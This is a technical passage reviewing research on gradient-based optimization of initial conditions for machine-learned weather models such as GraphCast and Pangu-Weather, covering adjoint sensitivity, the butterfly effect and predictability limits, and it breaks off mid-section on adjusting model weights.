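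By this reading, optimization changed the 2020 initial conditions more than the heatwave's. If the 2020 changes were normally distributed, a standard deviation of 0.33 K would mean a median absolute change of about 0.22 K, roughly four times the heatwave's 0.05 K. The comparison is rough, but the number of optimization rounds may partly explain the gap. The heatwave optimization ran for 100 rounds, while reaching 14 days in stages took 400, so Adam's short steps could move each value up to four times as far.

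### Every day of 2020

The heatwave left plenty of room for improvement because the control forecast was so inaccurate. An ordinary week might offer less to gain, or have no nearby starting state that improved the forecast. Vonich and Hakim therefore took the ERA5 states for 00 and 12 UTC on every day of 2020 and optimized each of the 732 separately over a 14-day window. For 61 of these start times, they repeated the optimization in 64-bit arithmetic over 32 days. They released the results as a preprint in 2025 and revised it in June 2026. The study has since passed peer review at a journal of the American Meteorological Society.

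On day ten, the optimized forecasts had on average 86% less weighted squared error over the globe than their controls, and the reduction ranged from 77% to 91% across individual forecasts. The square root of this error, which measures the typical error, fell by about 63% on average, with a range of 52% to 70%.

None of the 732 optimizations failed, which Vonich and Hakim reasonably call surprising. Meteorologists have known since the 1980s that some weather patterns are much easier to forecast than others, and even the best centres have occasional "busts", when a medium-range forecast goes badly wrong for a few days. A method for repairing forecasts should also work less well in some situations. The success rate could mean that every analysis contains errors that matter and that the method can find, or that the method is flexible enough to fit almost any ten-day target. When Vonich and Hakim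 started Pangu-Weather from the altered states, its forecasts improved by at most 21%, on day four, so at least part of the gain is specific to GraphCast. The choice of ERA5 does not seem to explain the gain, since twelve cases optimized on another reanalysis, MERRA-2, improved at least as much.

Vonich and Hakim later optimized 36 start times from 2017 and lowered GraphCast's loss by 79%, averaged over the ten-day window. This is less than 86%, but the average includes the early days, when the method gains less. In the 2020 study, the reduction on day four was 62%. They also report a 79% reduction for the height of the 500 hPa surface in 2017, but this is a larger gain because it measures root-mean-square error, and the squared error fell by about 96%.

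Each percentage also depends on the error in the control forecast. All of these controls come from the small, coarse version of GraphCast, which is less accurate than some other models. On the 2017 dates, the error in 500 hPa height was on average 14 m smaller in Pangu-Weather's control forecasts than in GraphCast's. A more accurate control has less error to remove, so an 86% reduction for this model may not carry over to the best model a forecast centre could run.

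### The shape of the error curve

In the optimized forecasts for 2020, the error doubles at a rate of roughly once a day between 6 and 24 hours after the start. From day 2.5 to day 14 it doubles only every 5.8 days, so it grows about fourfold over that period. The average optimized forecast is as accurate on day 15 as the average control forecast is on day 5.

The 5.8-day doubling time reflects both errors that the model adds as it runs and errors in the starting state that the optimization could not remove, so Vonich and Hakim warn against reading it as the atmosphere's own doubling time. The difference between two nearly identical GraphCast states doubles much faster, in about a day. The optimized forecast's error probably grows more slowly because fast-growing errors dominate the end of the window, so the optimization penalizes them heavily and finds a starting state in which they nearly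 cancel.

The error growth after the optimization window supports this. The loss for the 14-day optimizations covers only the first 14 days, so the forecast is not fitted to the outcome after that. Its error then grows at the rate the control's error did at earlier lead times, and the two curves meet near day 30. After day 14, the optimized forecast behaves much like an ordinary forecast started about ten days later from a fairly good state. The error curve for the 32-day optimizations bends in the same way after day 32, but less clearly.

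### How far ahead the gain lasts

For the heatwave, Vonich and Hakim lengthened the window until the optimized forecast was no better than the control, at about 22.5 days. They took this as a sign that the atmosphere's predictability lies at the upper end of recent estimates. They also suspected that 16-bit arithmetic had cut the gain short. The study of 2020 forecasts is consistent with that, since its 64-bit runs kept their advantage much longer. But it also used different dates and lengthened the window in stages, so the number format may not explain the whole difference.

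In the 64-bit runs the average error does not reach the control's level until about day 37. The loss is a poor guide at that range, though. GraphCast becomes unstable in forecasts of more than about 45 days, and the loss curves are already creeping upwards after day 35, when they should have levelled off. Vonich and Hakim therefore turned to the anomaly correlation coefficient (ACC), a standard measure in forecasting. It compares anomalies, which are departures from the normal weather for that place and time of year. The normal here is the ERA5 average for 1990 to 2019. With $d_f$ for the forecast's anomalies and $d_t$ for ERA5's, each after subtracting its global mean, and $w$ for the area of each grid cell,

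$$\text{ACC} = \frac{\sum w\, d_f\, d_t}{S_f\, S_t}$$

where $S_f$ and $S_t$ are the standard deviations of the two sets of anomalies over the globe. A value of 1 means that the patterns match perfectly, and 0 means that the forecast has no resemblance to the outcome beyond chance.

Two thresholds matter. Below the lower one, a correlation could be accidental. Vonich and Hakim calculated it from the number of forecasts, after allowing for the fact that forecasts started six days apart are not fully independent. At 35 days, the errors of neighbouring starts have a correlation of 0.08, so the 61 starts are worth

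$$N_{\text{eff}} = 61 \times \frac{1 - 0.08}{1 + 0.08} \approx 52$$

independent ones. With 52 cases, a correlation above 0.32 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The 500 hPa height of the optimized forecasts stayed above that value until day 33. The higher threshold is 0.6, which meteorologists commonly use as the limit of practical skill, and the optimized forecasts stayed above it until day 27.5.

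The week or so between the two dates is worth less than it may seem. If the forecast's anomalies are as strong as the real ones, its mean squared error (leaving aside any error in the global mean) works out as

$$\text{MSE} = 2\,S_t^2\,(1 - \text{ACC}).$$

A forecast that predicts the seasonal average every day has an error of $S_t^2$. The model's forecast has the same error at an ACC of 0.5, 80% of it at 0.6, and 136% of it at 0.32. Somewhere between day 27.5 and day 33, the optimized forecast's maps, used without adjustment, become less accurate than the seasonal average, although they still carry information about the coming weather.

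The limits of 33 and 27.5 days are for height, a smooth field that GraphCast forecasts better than the other variables, so the limits for temperature and wind come earlier. On a 1° grid the model can't represent thunderstorms or other small systems, and Vonich and Hakim restrict their conclusions to weather systems about a thousand kilometres across or larger.

An average over 61 forecasts can hide bad ones. Among the 32-day optimizations, the 30-day forecast with the largest height error began on 13 March 2020, but up to day 20 its maps still look very much like the real ones, with the strong ridge over Canada and the trough over Korea in place.

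Whether we can learn anything about the atmosphere from the 30-day figure depends on how we define predictability. Meteorologists have usually measured it by running one model twice from nearly identical states and finding the lead time at which the two runs differ as much as two random days. Vonich and Hakim define it for a single forecast, as the lead time beyond which adjusting the initial condition no longer lowers the error. Their method compares the model with real weather, whereas the older one assumes the model is perfect. But their limit also depends on the optimizer. If the optimizer gets stuck or runs out of numerical precision, the limit comes out too short, as probably happened with the heatwave. It comes out too long if the optimizer finds changes that happen to suit the model and the particular month.

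That last possibility has since made Vonich and Hakim more cautious. In a follow-up on the 2017 dates, they left ERA5's starting state alone and instead adjusted GraphCast's weights with a small set of corrections for each start time. This lowered the ten-day loss by 76%, nearly as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting state. Using a separate set for each day of the forecast lowered it by 87%, but made it harder to tell how much of the fit was real. They now write that the result makes it less certain that the 30-day skill they found earlier is evidence of a longer predictability limit.

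### Did the forecasts only become smoother?

Blurring a forecast can lower its squared error when a storm's position ten days ahead is uncertain. A strong storm forecast in the wrong place adds error both there and where the storm should have been, while a weak, spread-out low adds less. Neural networks trained to minimize squared error tend to produce such blurred forecasts at long lead times, and an optimizer that minimizes squared error could blur them further. Part of the 86% reduction might then come from weakening the forecast weather systems rather than predicting them more accurately.

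To check, Vonich and Hakim borrowed a method that Bonavita and Geer published in 2026. It splits the error into two parts:

$$\text{IE} = \bigl|\,S_t - S_f \cdot \text{ACC}\,\bigr|, \qquad \text{NE} = S_f \sqrt{1 - \text{ACC}^2}$$

The information error, IE, is the part of the real pattern that the forecast misses or exaggerates. The noise error, NE, is the strength of the part of the forecast that is unrelated to the real pattern. Their squares add up to the squared error. The activity, $S_f$, measures how strong the forecast's highs, lows and temperature contrasts are, so a blurred forecast has low activity.

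A made-up example shows why the split is useful. Set the activity of the real weather to 1.

| Forecast | Activity | ACC | IE | NE | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre pattern at full strength | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| The same pattern at half strength | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Better pattern at full strength | 1 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Halving the strength of the mediocre forecast lowers its squared error by a quarter, although the forecaster has learned nothing new. The information error rises, whereas a real improvement lowers it and leaves the activity near 1. The correlation alone can't reveal the difference, because it ignores strength and stays at 0.5 in both versions.

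Vonich and Hakim ran the check on the 61 long forecasts for 500 hPa height, temperature two metres above the ground, west–east wind at 250 hPa and humidity at 700 hPa. In all four, the optimized forecasts had much lower information error than the controls. Their activity stayed close to ERA5's except in humidity, which was smoothed the most, so the improvement in humidity is more suspect than the others.

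Smoothing is also a smaller problem in GraphCast than in many learned models. ECMWF has measured the activity of GraphCast's ten-day forecasts at 7% below that of the IFS analysis, one of the smallest losses among the learned models. After about day 15, activity rises again in both the control and the optimized forecasts, and after day 25 to 30 it is consistently too high. Vonich and Hakim suspect that this comes from the same instability that appears in longer runs. The excess activity increases the forecasts' squared error, which penalizes exaggerated highs and lows more than faint ones. So blurring can't explain the skill they report at 27.5 days, although the forecast maps at that range show stronger weather than the real atmosphere has.

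### Hindcasts, not better forecasts

The percentages above all come from hindcasts, because the optimization uses the analyses that the forecast is meant to match. Improving a 14-day forecast that starts on 1 June requires the analyses for 1 to 15 June, which are not all available until 15 June. By then, a forecaster would do better to start an ordinary forecast from the 15 June analysis. That analysis has some error, but far less than a 14-day forecast, even an optimized one.

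This is why Vonich and Hakim present the work as an existence proof. They show that there are initial conditions close to ERA5 from which GraphCast follows the real weather for about a month. They leave open whether anyone can find such initial conditions in real time, without knowing the outcome.

A small part of the improvement would be available in advance. Some of the changes recur from case to case, and Vonich and Hakim averaged all 732 perturbations to isolate them. Adding this average to every ERA5 starting state lowered the loss by 1 to 2% over 30 days. That may overstate the benefit, because they tested the average on the same 732 start times they used to compute it.

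## Do learned models respond to small changes as physics-based models do?

The error reductions in the heatwave and 2020 hindcasts depend on GraphCast's gradient, which may not reflect how the real atmosphere responds to small changes. A researcher can check a learned model's gradient by comparing it with one already computed for the same storm using the adjoint of a physics-based model. Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) did this for the storm Xynthia in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*

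### Storm Xynthia

Storm Xynthia killed more than 50 people in western Europe in February 2010. It began south of the Azores on the edge of an atmospheric river, a long band of moist air flowing from the tropics towards the mid-latitudes. The river was about 6,500 km long and 700 km wide and held up to 30 kg of water vapour above each square metre, enough for 30 mm of rain if all of it fell. The storm strengthened quickly as it passed Portugal and northern Spain, and reached western France on 28 February with winds above 30 metres per second.

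The adjoint results come from a 2014 study by Doyle and colleagues, who used COAMPS, a regional model from the US Naval Research Laboratory. Doyle also worked on the new comparison. The learned model was the Spherical Fourier Neural Operator (SFNO), the version of FourCastNet adapted to the sphere, which has a 0.25° grid and moves forward six hours at a time. Both forecasts start at 12 UTC on 26 February and end 36 hours later. The quantity to differentiate is the kinetic energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay. Baño-Medina and colleagues averaged it over the $N$ grid points between 43° and 48° north and between 0° and 6° west:

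$$\text{KE} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i}\left(u_i^2 + v_i^2\right)$$

Here $u$ is the west–east wind and $v$ is the south–north wind. The researchers ran SFNO forward for six steps and carried the gradient back through all six, which takes minutes on a single ordinary processor. The result was a map for each variable showing where a small increase at the start would strengthen or weaken the wind over the bay a day and a half later.

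The SFNO maps look much like the adjoint maps. In both, the wind over the bay depends most on a filament of moist air about 40 km wide inside the atmospheric river, stretching from west of the Azores towards Portugal. The gradient is positive along the filament and negative on either side, so the storm becomes stronger if the filament is moister and the air beside it drier. The gradients for the south–north wind form the same S-shaped pattern in both models, along a trough west of Portugal. In both, the dependence on moisture is strongest between the surface and about 450 hPa, roughly the lowest six kilometres of the atmosphere. When Baño-Medina and colleagues lengthened the SFNO forecast from 24 to 48 hours, the sensitive areas moved further west, as expected if westerly winds carry disturbances towards the storm.

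SFNO's gradients are blurrier and have lower peaks than those in the adjoint maps, even though SFNO's grid is finer than the maps' 45 km grid. Learned models tend to resolve less detail than their grids allow, and the moist filament is less than two SFNO cells wide.

SFNO also depends heavily on geopotential, which is the height of the pressure surfaces multiplied by gravity. COAMPS calculates geopotential from its other variables, so its adjoint has no matching gradient. Baño-Medina and colleagues found the same dependence in two typhoons, Lupit and Nuri. A likely reason is that the distance between two pressure surfaces depends on the temperature of the air between them, so a network can get much of its temperature information from the heights. The researchers think this dependence partly masks the influence of the other variables. It may explain why their perturbations changed the storm's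 surface pressure less than the adjoint study's did.

SFNO's forecast winds over the bay also depend on conditions high in the atmosphere. Baño-Medina and colleagues know of no physical reason for this and suspect a spurious correlation. Such an error matters more for optimization than for ordinary forecasting, because gradient descent follows spurious gradients just as it follows real ones.

The researchers describe the comparison as purely qualitative, since they judged the maps by eye and did not score the agreement. SFNO started from ERA5 and COAMPS from the US Global Forecast System, and some variables had only a near equivalent in the other model, such as relative humidity for specific humidity. Xynthia was also in SFNO's training data, but the researchers argue that this hardly matters because the storm made up only 0.01% of the training samples. That seems reasonable, because a network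 that had only memorized the storm's path would be unlikely to reproduce the adjoint's filament. The larger weakness is that the study compares the two gradients for only one storm.

### Sensitivity, not a better forecast

The Xynthia study measured sensitivity and did not reduce forecast error. Baño-Medina and colleagues differentiated the wind energy in the forecast with a single backward pass, and did not take repeated steps towards a better starting state. Vonich and Hakim instead differentiate the gap between the forecast and ERA5.

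They did alter the initial condition, but only to check that the gradient predicted what the full model would do. Each change was

$$\Delta X = 0.4\,(F - X)^2\,\frac{\partial\,\text{KE}}{\partial X},$$

where $X$ is the starting value and $F$ is the forecast value at the same place 36 hours later. The squared term allows larger changes in quantities that vary a lot during the forecast. The researchers chose the factor 0.4 to keep the changes near typical analysis errors, which reach about 1 K for temperature and 1 metre per second for wind.

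Adding this perturbation raised the kinetic energy over the bay by up to 70 m² s⁻², and subtracting it lowered the energy by as much. The control forecast exceeded 200 m² s⁻² in places. An energy of 200 corresponds to a wind of 20 metres per second, and a change of 70 would raise that to about 23 or lower it to about 16. Because the two responses were nearly equal and opposite, the model still seems to have been responding almost linearly after 36 hours, and adjoints work well when the response is close to linear. The same perturbation hardly changed the forecast when the researchers moved it 20° west, away from the sensitive area.

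Baño-Medina and colleagues compared these forecasts with the control and with the 2014 results, but did not test whether either perturbation brought the forecast closer to the real storm. They report that SFNO's unperturbed control forecast had a smaller error over the bay than the IFS (58 against 82 m² s⁻²). That comparison favors SFNO, because it used ERA5 as the truth and the IFS had started from a different analysis.

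CW3E (2025), the Scripps Institution of Oceanography centre that led the study, suggests using such gradients to decide where to send reconnaissance aircraft and, in some cases, to replace physics-based sensitivity calculations. The first use seems safer, because an aircraft sent to the wrong place wastes a flight but still collects real measurements.

### Hurricane Ian

A gradient of the forecast error itself is closer to what Vonich and Hakim use. Perkan, Zaplotnik and Skok (2025) computed one for Hurricane Ian in *Forecast Error Diagnostics in Neural Weather Models*. Their network, ConvCastNet, has a coarse 3° grid and 12-hour steps. They started the forecast on 23 September 2022, when Ian was a tropical depression in the central Caribbean. For lead times of 6, 8, 10 and 12 days, they summed the absolute errors in a box around the storm and calculated how the sum would change with each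 number in the initial condition.

Up to day eight, the error depended mostly on the west–east wind over the Caribbean, in the middle of the troposphere (the lowest layer of the atmosphere). At 10 and 12 days, the sensitive areas extended upstream to the northern and western Pacific, Asia and Europe, but hardly at all across the equator. Near the Caribbean islands, the gradient was negative at 18° north and positive at 22° north, so a stronger westerly wind at 18° and a weaker one at 22° would reduce the error. Perkan and colleagues infer that the subtropical jet stream should have been slightly further south in the initial conditions. The error also depended on the temperature of the sea surface, much more than on that of land or ice.

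All of this fits what meteorologists know about hurricanes, which draw energy from warm water and follow the surrounding winds, and about the jet stream waves that carry disturbances eastward. But nobody checked these gradients against an adjoint, and ConvCastNet can't represent the hurricane's core because its 3° cells are about 330 km wide. The results for days 10 and 12 need particular caution because the network's forecasts of 500 hPa height are useful for only about 8.5 days on average. By day 10 it had Ian on the wrong track, so the gradient describes how to adjust a forecast that had already failed. The gradient shows that moving the jet would have helped this network, but it doesn't show whether the analysis of the jet on 23 September was wrong.

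Perkan and colleagues also measured influence without a gradient. During a forecast, they replaced the network's values in one region with those of ERA5 and checked whether the forecast improved elsewhere. Correcting the tropics made no significant difference to the mid-latitudes over eight days, even though the gradient for errors between 40.5° and 49.5° north showed considerable sensitivity to humidity near the equator. They suggest that the influence of the mid-latitudes and polar regions was strong enough to make the tropical contribution negligible. A large gradient in a region therefore doesn't guarantee that correcting the starting state there will improve the forecast much.

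### Accurate forecasts can hide wrong gradients

A network can make excellent forecasts and still have the wrong gradients. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, tested a network on the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that behave chaotically and whose gradients can be calculated directly. The network predicted the system a short time ahead almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.9999, but its gradients could be furthest from the true ones where its forecasts were best.

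A learned weather model can forecast accurately and still respond wrongly to small changes in its input. Adding $0.001\sin(1000x)$ to a function, for example, changes its value by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 1. Training on forecast errors constrains the values directly and the slopes only indirectly. Longer training forecasts probably help, because a wrong response to small differences will eventually make the forecast worse.

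A learned climate model has also responded differently from physics-based models. *Sensitivity Analysis for Climate Science with Generative Flow Models* (Dobra, Pidstrigach and colleagues, 2025) computed gradients through cBottle, a network that generates atmospheric states from sea-surface temperatures. The gradients matched cBottle's own response to changes in its input. But in the Pacific, the effect of sea-surface temperature on the planet's radiation balance was 10 to 100 times larger in cBottle than in physics-based models. Checking a gradient against the model it came from can catch programming mistakes, but not errors in the model itself.

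### Very small errors grow too slowly

The Xynthia perturbations were about as large as analysis errors, but much smaller perturbations give a different result. In physics-based models, a tiny perturbation grows fastest where there is convection and where condensing water releases heat. It affects even the largest scales after about two weeks (Selz and Craig, 2026, *Can AI‐based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*). This is the butterfly effect, and its distinguishing feature is that smaller perturbations grow faster at first.

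Researchers test for the butterfly effect by running an ensemble from slightly different starting states, then repeating it with differences ten, a hundred or a thousand times smaller. In *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) found that the differences in the learned model grew at much the same rate whatever their initial size. With such growth, each halving of the initial error extends the forecast by the same number of days, so they concluded that such models "incorrectly suggest unlimited atmospheric predictability".

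Selz and Craig's 2026 study covered more models, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In some models, small perturbations grew no faster than larger ones. In others, small perturbations did grow faster, but Selz and Craig traced the faster growth entirely to numerical noise.

The learned models are still chaotic. Their forecasts from nearby starting states diverge exponentially, as in Lorenz-63, which has no small scales and hence no butterfly effect in the strict sense. The learned models lack the extra burst of growth that small scales cause.

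### Coarse training data as the cause

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues propose in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) that coarse training data cause the missing growth. They first trained networks to predict yesterday's weather from today's, using the same architecture, data and loss as an ordinary forecast model but swapping the input and output.

This should fail badly, because the atmosphere dissipates energy. Heat spreading along a metal bar is a simple example. If $k$ measures how tightly packed the ripples in the bar's temperature are, and $\kappa$ how quickly the metal conducts heat, a ripple changes over time $t$ by the factor

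$$e^{-\kappa k^2 t} \text{ going forwards, and } e^{+\kappa k^2 t} \text{ going backwards.}$$

Diffusion makes a ripple fade a hundred times faster if it is ten times shorter. When diffusion is run backwards, ripples grow at those same rates, so tiny rounding errors in the shortest ripples soon outgrow the rest of the solution. Weather equations fail for the same reason when they are run backwards.

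On ERA5, the backward network predicted 500 hPa height skilfully (anomaly correlation above 0.6) for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for the forward network. The gap indicates that the data retain some of the atmosphere's irreversibility. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that the gap was wider in the tropics, where heating and dissipation are stronger. They found the same pattern in PlaSim, a physics-based climate model, so ERA5's regular corrections from observations can't be the explanation.

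Coarse data are a proposed explanation for both the success of the backward network and the missing butterfly effect. ERA5 does not resolve individual thunderstorms, and a network with a 24-hour step does not have to represent what happens within a day. The network learns the average effect of these small, fast motions on the large ones. It therefore behaves like a calmer atmosphere, in which errors grow more slowly and running backward in time causes less error.

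The best evidence comes from Lorenz 96, a much simpler system that links 8 slow variables, standing for large-scale weather, to 256 fast ones. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained 12 networks on it, some forwards and some backwards, with the same architecture and squared-error loss, and varied only the training data. Some were trained on only the slow variables with a long time step, roughly as real weather models are. These networks had accurate forecasts, useful backward predictions and no butterfly effect. Networks trained on all the variables at the shortest time step had rapid error growth, like the original equations, but their backward predictions blew up and their forecasts were about seven times worse than the first group's.

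This is also evidence against the idea that squared-error training removes the butterfly effect by blurring forecasts, because every network used the same loss and the effect appeared when the data were complete enough.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested the four published versions of Pangu-Weather, a real weather model, with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. They ran each version on its own, without retraining. The 24-hour version stayed skilful for 9.3 days, and the one-hour version for only 2.0 days. In the one-hour version, small perturbations grew quickly, starting at the smallest scales and spreading to larger ones.

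This test is less conclusive than the one on Lorenz 96. The one-hour model needs 24 steps to cover a day, and each step adds its own error, so part of the loss of skill may not come from the butterfly effect. The model's small-scale spread also exceeded the level that ERA5's own variations should allow, and the fastest growth didn't always coincide with rain, whereas in physics-based models it does. Hassanzadeh and colleagues call the growth "butterfly-like" and don't claim that it is the real butterfly effect.

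### Why the findings are compatible

The Xynthia and butterfly experiments use perturbations of very different sizes. Baño-Medina and colleagues changed temperatures by up to about 1 K, in patterns that followed an atmospheric river thousands of kilometres long, and looked only 36 hours ahead. The butterfly experiments use perturbations as small as a thousandth of a reference size and look for rapid growth that starts in individual clouds. A network can learn how large differences between air masses develop because they are in the training data, but the data don't include the growth of a tiny disturbance inside a thunderstorm.

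Selz and Craig (2023) found that errors as large as those in current analyses grew mostly realistically in a learned model's large weather systems, apart from a short initial decay. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also found that large perturbations grew similarly in learned and physics-based models.

*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compares four learned ensemble models with the physics-based IFS ensemble, using 50 members each and a single start date, 26 June 2021. For patterns about 4,000 km across and larger, the spread in NeuralGCM, FourCastNet3 and AIFS ENS caught up with the IFS after about 12 hours and then grew at the same rate. At about 400 km, NeuralGCM started with less than a tenth of the IFS's spread and never caught up, although spread at that scale should have grown quickly. NeuralGCM contains a physics solver for the large-scale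 flow, so adding one is not enough to restore the missing growth.

The optimized perturbations for 2020 are closer in size to Xynthia's, so a learned model's early response to them is probably realistic, at least for their broad features. It is harder to defend the realism of the response over ten days or a month. In the atmosphere, small-scale motions keep disturbing the large-scale flow, and GraphCast has no equivalent, so an improvement to the starting state could last longer in GraphCast than in the atmosphere.

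### Is the atmosphere more predictable, or are the models too calm?

Vonich and Hakim took the 33-day skill of their optimized forecasts as evidence that large-scale weather may be predictable for longer than the usual two-week limit. The usual objection, that errors grow too slowly in learned models, doesn't fully rebut their argument. Slow error growth would keep a model's forecasts close to one another for a long time, but Vonich and Hakim compared the forecasts with the weather that occurred. If small-scale disturbances made the large-scale flow random after two weeks, it would be surprising for a model without them to follow the real flow for a month.

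The two-week limit comes largely from physics-based models, which have their own faults. Hassanzadeh and colleagues caution that a learned model isn't wrong merely because it disagrees with a physics-based one. They think the success of learned models is a reason to re-examine predictability theory.

Their Lorenz 96 results nevertheless give a reason for doubt, because the correct answer is known there. In the network trained on coarse data, large-scale errors grew about eight times more slowly than in the real system. That network also forecast much better than the one with realistic error growth. So a model can forecast well and still greatly exaggerate how far ahead forecasting is possible.

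The optimized forecasts could also match real weather because the optimization uses hindsight. Suppose a cluster of thunderstorms that was unpredictable on day zero pushes the jet stream north on day eight. The optimization uses ERA5 for the whole window, so it can find a small change on day zero that pushes GraphCast's jet north at the right time for a different reason. The forecast would then match the weather even though the weather wasn't predictable. Vonich and Hakim's later experiment with adjusted weights makes this explanation more plausible, and it made them less certain of their original interpretation.

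A stronger test would be to estimate the starting state from observations available at the time and check whether the forecast stays skilful beyond two weeks. The skill would have to hold across many start dates, because a single ensemble member can also match the weather for a long time by chance.

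## Do optimized states correct the analysis or compensate for the model?

An optimized perturbation to the initial condition can improve GraphCast's forecast either by correcting errors in the ERA5 analysis of the starting day or by compensating in advance for errors GraphCast makes as it runs. Only a correction to the analysis brings the starting state closer to the real atmosphere and should reliably help other good models.

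Let $e$ be the error in the analysis, and let $m$ be the error that the model would make by the end of the forecast even from a perfect start. For small changes, the forecast multiplies any change in the start by a matrix $L$, the product of the step matrices used in the adjoint method. The control forecast therefore misses the truth by $Le + m$, and the optimization looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that satisfies

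$$L\delta \approx -(Le + m).$$

This equation does not separate the two errors on the right. We can write the solution as $\delta = -e + c$, where $-e$ is the correction and $c$ is the compensation, chosen so that $Lc \approx -m$. If we start a second model, with its own $L'$ and $m'$, from the altered state, its miss changes from $L'e + m'$ to $L'c + m'$. With no compensation, only the second model's own error $m'$ remains. If the change was all compensation, the second model starts with a new error $c$, which helps only if its own errors resemble those of the first model.

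A hypothetical example shows how an optimized state can both correct the analysis and compensate for the model. Suppose a pattern grows eightfold in both models and the analysis has 0.125 units too little of it, which makes each forecast 1 unit too low. Model A's own errors lower its forecast by another 3 units, and model B's lower its forecast by another 1.

| Amount of the pattern added | Model A falls short by | Model B falls short by |
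|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.125 (the true correction) | 3 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −2 |

Optimizing the initial conditions through model A leads to the bottom row. Model B's forecast improves until halfway there, at 0.25, then worsens until it overshoots by as much as it originally fell short. The correction that works best for model B is twice the true one because both models err in the same direction. A change to the initial conditions can therefore improve both models' forecasts and still misrepresent the atmosphere.

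### Key analysis errors

Meteorologists debated this question before learned models existed. In the 1990s, Rabier, Klinker and their colleagues used adjoint models to find the change to the initial conditions that most reduced the 48-hour forecast error, and called the results "key analysis errors". According to Vonich and Hakim, Isaksen and colleagues then showed in 2005 that different ways of measuring the forecast error gave markedly different perturbations, all of which improved the forecast by a similar amount, so at most one of them could have been the actual error in the analysis.

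Other researchers ran transplant experiments, starting one centre's model from another centre's analysis. These experiments generally linked errors that vary from case to case to the analysis, and persistent biases to the model. Starting Pangu-Weather from a state that Vonich and Hakim optimized through GraphCast is the same kind of transplant.

### The heatwave transferred well

The first test of one model's optimized state in another model favoured correction of the analysis over compensation for the model. Vonich and Hakim started Pangu-Weather from GraphCast's optimized state for the 2021 heatwave. The two models differ in architecture, grid and time step, and Pangu-Weather had played no part in the optimization. Its ten-day forecast nevertheless improved almost as much as GraphCast's.

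They also tested whether the gain depended on fine detail by truncating the perturbation at T60, which removes waves that fit more than 60 times around the globe (wavelengths under about 670 km). Pangu-Weather's forecasts improved by a similar amount with only the longer waves. From the two results, Vonich and Hakim concluded that model error was an unimportant part of the perturbation.

The truncation rules out a grid-scale pattern that only GraphCast responds to. But one event is not enough to support the conclusion about model error. Both networks learned from ERA5, so they could share an error, and a large-scale change to the initial conditions that compensates for it would pass both tests.

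Miyawaki, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *On the robustness of AI model forecast skill and initial condition uncertainty*, repeated the transplant with more models. They ran eight learned models from both Vonich and Hakim's optimized state and the initial state of the one IFS ensemble member that had forecast the heatwave 12 days ahead. Forecast accuracy varied widely. They reported this in a conference abstract without a figure for each model, so it is unclear how many of the eight improved. But if the optimized state simply corrected the analysis, the results should have been more uniform.

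Miyawaki and colleagues also ran 1,000-member ensembles in NeuralGCM and found that more than one starting state led to an accurate long forecast. The atmosphere had only one state on 20 June, so an accurate forecast of the heatwave is weak evidence that its starting state was the true one. Miyawaki and colleagues suspect that the good starting states cancel model error.

### Over 732 starts, most of the gain did not transfer

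The heatwave was a single case in which the control forecast had failed badly. For 2020, Vonich and Hakim ran Pangu-Weather from all 732 optimized states. Pangu-Weather improved most on day four, when its squared error was on average 21% lower than its control's, compared with 62% lower for GraphCast. Some Pangu-Weather forecasts were worse than their controls, while no GraphCast forecast was worse than its control at ten days. Vonich and Hakim dropped their earlier view and now describe the perturbations as partly improving the analysis and partly correcting errors specific to the model.

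The optimized state for the heatwave may have transferred better because its optimization ran for fewer rounds and probably changed the starting state less. In the made-up example, model B also does best when the optimization stops early. No experiment has tested this explanation on the heatwave.

Vonich and Hakim give four technical reasons why the transfer figure could understate the real correction.

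1. Pangu-Weather has its own biases, which dilute the benefit of a better start.
2. GraphCast takes two states six hours apart, so the optimization can adjust how fast the weather is changing as well as the weather itself. Pangu-Weather takes one state and loses half of the optimized information.
3. Pangu-Weather has no input for vertical velocity or precipitation, so any improvement in those fields is lost too.
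4. The optimized state has a 1° grid, and interpolating it to Pangu-Weather's 0.25° grid introduces errors.

The fourth reason probably explains little of the gap, because the control forecasts also started from 1° data interpolated to the finer grid. The second is ambiguous. Adjusting the six-hour change could correct a real error in ERA5, but it also gives the optimization another way to offset GraphCast's faults. The first reason is sound because even a perfect analysis would leave Pangu-Weather with its own error $m'$. A gain well below GraphCast's therefore doesn't prove that the difference comes from compensating for GraphCast's faults.

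*Investigations into the Reaction of the Pangu ML Weather Model* (Buttery, 2026) suggests a fifth reason. Buttery started Pangu-Weather from analyses from the Unified Model, the UK Met Office's physics-based system, instead of ERA5. The forecasts first drifted towards ERA5, as differences fixed to particular places shrank, and only later moved away from it. Pangu-Weather therefore seems to erase part of any steady departure from ERA5, even if it is an improvement. This would mostly weaken the part of the perturbation that recurs from day to day, which is small. Buttery also found that Pangu-Weather's 24-hour steps, which Vonich and Hakim used, erase less of a steady departure than its 6-hour steps do.

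### Changing the model instead of the weather

Vonich and Hakim attacked the question from the other side in their follow-up on 36 start times from 2017, which adjusted GraphCast's weights and left the state alone. If errors in the starting state caused most of the miss, this should help much less. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a technique that developers use to retune large language models cheaply. It leaves the original weights in place and adds a small correction to selected weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices,

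$$\delta W = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{r}}\, B A,$$

where the rank $r$ sets how thin they are and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. At rank 1, $B$ is a single column and $A$ is a single row.

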